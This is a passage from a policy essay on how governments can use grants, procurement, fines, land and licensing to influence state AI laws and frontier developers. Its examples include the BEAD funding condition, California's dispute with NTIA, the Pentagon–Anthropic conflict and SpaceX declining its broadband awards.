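President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), he gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also directed NTIA to make states on the list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment funds", the money left after a state has paid for its networks. About $21 billion was left because in June 2025 NTIA had cancelled the plans it had approved and made states seek cheaper bids, including from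 satellite companies.

The order also required every agency to consider the same condition for its discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. Trump promised to exempt state laws on child safety, among other subjects, but only from the legislation he planned to propose to Congress. The funding section of the order has no such exception.

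### What the government withheld

NTIA missed the 11 March 2026 deadline for guidance and said it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September NTIA announced that some of the money would pay for service in places that earlier rounds had missed. The next day it said guidance on other uses would not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of the month, six senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance.

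By early December 2026, most of the $21 billion had not reached any state, and no state appears to have lost any of it because of an AI law. Commerce doesn't seem to have published its list of onerous laws. NTIA had approved the construction plans of all 56 states and territories, including California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws.

A funding condition gives a state a reason to comply only if compliance changes what the state receives. States with no AI laws have waited as long as California for this money, so a state would not yet have gained any funding by repealing a law.

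The threat affected some legislators. Missouri planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion on construction, which left $900 million at risk. In April, Missouri lawmakers hesitated over a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm an AI model caused, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The bill's sponsor said he would ask the White House for feedback. In Louisiana, representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed them.

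NTIA's chief of staff had said the agency was interested in only a "handful" of laws that directly affect AI development. But without a list, legislators had to guess which laws those were or ask the administration. This gave the administration influence over bills it might never have punished. The money may not have been the main reason in either state, since both have Republican legislatures that would listen to a Republican president anyway. Illinois faced the same threat and still enacted its audit law in July 2026.

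### Why the states have not had their day in court

Broadband Breakfast's June article said the administration's effort had "stalled in the courts" but cited only threats to sue, including one from Colorado's attorney general. Until Commerce lists a law or withholds a state's money, a court could easily find a challenge premature.

If a court hears the case, the states have a good argument that NTIA cannot refuse a state its whole share of BEAD funding over an unrelated policy. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, explains that Congress set each state's share by a formula based on how many places lacked service. NTIA may reject a state's plan for spending its share if the plan is not in "the public interest", but money that one state doesn't use must go to the others under the same formula. The formula would mean very little if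 NTIA could withhold a state's whole share for unrelated reasons.

The administration apparently reasons that AI applications need fast networks, so state AI laws reduce demand for the networks that BEAD pays for. McGrail replies that the same reasoning would let NTIA punish states for their cryptocurrency laws. He works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with a stake in state AI laws, but his reading fits the statute much better than the administration's. He also acknowledges that the states' coercion argument is weak, because even the most exposed states would lose only about 2% to 3% of a year's spending, far below the share that the Supreme Court found coercive in the Medicaid case.

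According to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026), three senior House Democrats made another objection in March. They called the condition an unlawful impoundment, meaning the executive would be refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated.

An unlawful condition could survive because the states may find it harder to get a court to rule on it than to show that it is unlawful. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies. It also sent challenges to a single court, which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. The states would have to rely on the Constitution or persuade that court that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not a decision under the statute. CIPA, by contrast, protects local decisions from federal agencies.

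### California accepts a grant and disputes its terms

California's dispute with NTIA over another BEAD condition is a useful parallel, although it concerns state broadband rules, not AI rules. The grant terms of November 2025 include "Condition 50", which stops a state from enforcing price regulation or net neutrality rules against any internet provider that takes BEAD money. (Net neutrality rules require providers to treat all websites alike.) The restriction covers existing and future state laws and lasts 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. It applies to all of a provider's customers in the state, including those outside BEAD-funded projects.

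California's construction grant was worth $1.42 billion and would connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for net neutrality, estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). This is an opponent's upper estimate, but even a tenth of it would exceed the grant.

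California accepted the grant on 3 November despite the federal condition, but said it still wanted to enforce its rules, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. In a letter to the federal government, it called the condition vague and denied that it overrode state law. The state said it would not sign contracts with internet providers until it had settled the disagreement, and might sue, according to UA.News' *California accepts $1.42 billion with reservations over state laws*. NTIA answered that the letter was not part of the grant agreement. The two sides had therefore signed a document while disagreeing about what it required, and the delay would keep people waiting longer for broadband.

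A recipient can refuse a funding condition, comply with it, cheat, or accept it openly under protest. California took the last option, which preserved its claim to the money and made it hard for anyone to accuse it of knowingly making a false promise. A state could respond to an AI condition in the same way.

NTIA also has an easy way to detect violations. In May it told internet providers to report any state that left the required language out of its contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026). Providers have a strong incentive to report because they benefit from the condition. AI developers would have the same incentive to report a state that enforced a law it had promised to suspend.

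### Conditions on companies that sell to the government

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a public benefit, before they use it. Unless it grants a waiver, an agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards. These requirements apply to the agency, but a company that wants the sale has a reason to supply good test results.

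In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model. This condition concerns political content and does little to limit dangerous abilities.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the company's limits on the use of its Claude models. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, arguing that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance and that current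 models were too unreliable to control weapons alone.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could also stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March Rita Lin, the federal judge who had ruled for the University of California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

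Here the government was using its buying power to remove a developer's safeguards. In January 2025, President Biden had tried to use federal land for the opposite purpose. His order offered sites for large AI data centres to companies that would follow security standards for their buildings, equipment and model weights. The companies also had to agree to help the government evaluate the national security risks of models they ran there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before any data centre had opened under it. Both presidents were using the government's powers as a buyer and owner, so neither needed a new law, and a successor could reverse either policy as quickly as it was made.

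### Contracts and fines against revenue

Public figures for developers' revenue are unreliable. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, but it relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Reuters had reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures scale up recent income to a full year, and no auditor has confirmed either.

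The table uses a round $70 billion a year, or about $192 million a day.

| Loss | Amount | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum fine under California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.001% |
| A whole $200 million Pentagon contract | $200 million | 0.3% |
| One FRONTIER Act violation, at the maximum for a year | $365 million | 0.5% |
| The EU's maximum fine for a general-purpose model, 3% of worldwide turnover | $2.1 billion | 3% |
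| Breaking a FRONTIER Act emergency order for a year | $3.65 billion | 5.2% |
| A 30-day halt to all sales | $5.8 billion | 8.2% |

Even if the true revenue were half as high, the whole Pentagon contract would equal only 0.6% of a year's sales. The contract could also run for more than a year, which would make its annual share even smaller.

The EU's percentage keeps pace with a company's growth better than a fixed sum, but it lags because the Commission applies it to the previous year's turnover. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, so a fine in late 2026 would probably be no more than about $600 million, less than 1% of what the company was reportedly earning by then.

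Suppose a new model would raise a $70 billion company's revenue by 10%, or $583 million a month. An honest finding that the model needs stronger safeguards would delay its release by two months and cost the company about $1.2 billion in revenue. If the company releases the model anyway and the government discovers the violation after 180 days, the maximum FRONTIER Act fine for one violation is $180 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model even if it were certain to be caught. The government would have to prove seven separate violations over the same period before the fines exceeded the revenue the company would have lost by delaying.

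Developers care about more than fines. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without facing a fine, and a company that hid a dangerous result would also risk lawsuits and losing customers and staff. But the law is most needed for developers that would take those risks.

### SpaceX gives up a grant

On 23 November 2026, SpaceX turned down its BEAD awards for Starlink, its satellite internet service. It had won about $738 million to serve 476,000 rural homes and businesses, according to a tally by Connected Nation that Neenan (2026), in *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don’t Like SpaceX’s BEAD Deal*, cites. (Administration officials gave a lower figure of roughly $636 million.)

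SpaceX objected to the states' financial reporting requirements and penalties for default. In a January letter to the states, it argued that a company that builds and launches its own satellites has few invoices to show. Some states also wanted SpaceX to pay for a replacement provider wherever it failed to deliver. *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which had bid far less than any company laying cable could, said this liability might be "tens of times higher" than its payments. If a replacement cost 20 times what SpaceX was paid for a home, defaulting on one home in twenty would cost it as much as the whole award.

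In the conditional funding model, SpaceX's cost of complying seems to have exceeded the grant. But SpaceX also had a way to refuse the money and keep some of the benefits that came with it. NTIA drafted a contract under which SpaceX would serve the same locations for $0, with minimum service standards and performance tests but without the financial terms. A state that signs it can't give BEAD money to a competitor at those locations. If a state declines, it must find another provider at a cost "comparable" to SpaceX's original award, which is difficult because SpaceX bid low.

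SpaceX gave the states a different reason for refusing, saying it could not accept public money for a network it had already built with private investment. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute, a broadband policy group, agreed that Starlink had never needed the grant, but thought the company cared more about preventing subsidised competition. Both explanations fit the deal and suggest that the money was not what SpaceX valued most.

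NTIA had refused to relax these terms earlier in the year, when SpaceX also wanted to keep the money. SpaceX still wanted protection from subsidised rivals, which the states could offer, and NTIA could have made that protection conditional on the penalties for default. A frontier developer with private investors could just as easily turn down a research grant, so to get safeguards in return, a government would need to offer something the developer could not buy elsewhere.

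### What a government could withhold instead

A developer that loses a government contract loses more than the contract's value if the loss frightens away other customers. That is why the supply-chain label worried Anthropic far more than losing $200 million would have. But such a label is a bad model for safety enforcement because the extra damage has no fixed limit and doesn't depend on how serious the violation was. The government also depends on its suppliers, so an agency that has built its work around one developer's model will hesitate to remove it, much as agencies hesitate to cut off funding to schools.

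Subsidised computing time would matter a great deal to a university laboratory or a start-up, but much less to the largest developers, whose investors and partners are spending far more on data centres than Congress is likely to offer in grants. A safety condition on public computing would therefore mostly bind the developers whose models are least likely to be dangerous.

Land and electricity are more promising because money can't always buy them quickly. If a federal site let a company open a data centre a year early, the company might accept strict security terms in return. The government has most to offer before construction, when the company can still choose a private site or another country. Afterwards the company can't move the building, so losing the lease would be a severe penalty, but officials would be reluctant to shut down a service that millions of people use. A good agreement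 would therefore set out smaller penalties in advance. It would also have to cover the company's models wherever they run, or the company could keep its riskiest work at another site.

Protection from lawsuits costs the treasury nothing at first, and its value to a developer rises with the damage the developer could expect to cause. For a developer with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, full immunity would be worth up to $500 million, more than the Pentagon contract. A law could withdraw the protection if the developer's safety finding turned out to be knowingly false, so the penalty would grow with the damage. But when an honest finding was wrong, injured people would bear their own losses. A developer that doubted courts would hold it liable, or that couldn't pay such a judgment, would concede little in exchange for the protection.

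Permission to sell is the only benefit on this list that every large developer needs. Investors fund these companies largely because they can sell in the American market. For a developer with $70 billion in annual sales, each day without any sales would cost about 190 times the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum fine for one violation.

This would be licensing rather than conditional funding. A government that could stop all of a company's sales could also use that power to settle unrelated disputes, as the Pentagon case suggests. Officials would hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and businesses already rely on. Withholding permission for a new model while the old one stays on sale would be much easier to justify. Existing customers would keep the model they have, and the developer would have a strong reason to produce the missing test results quickly.
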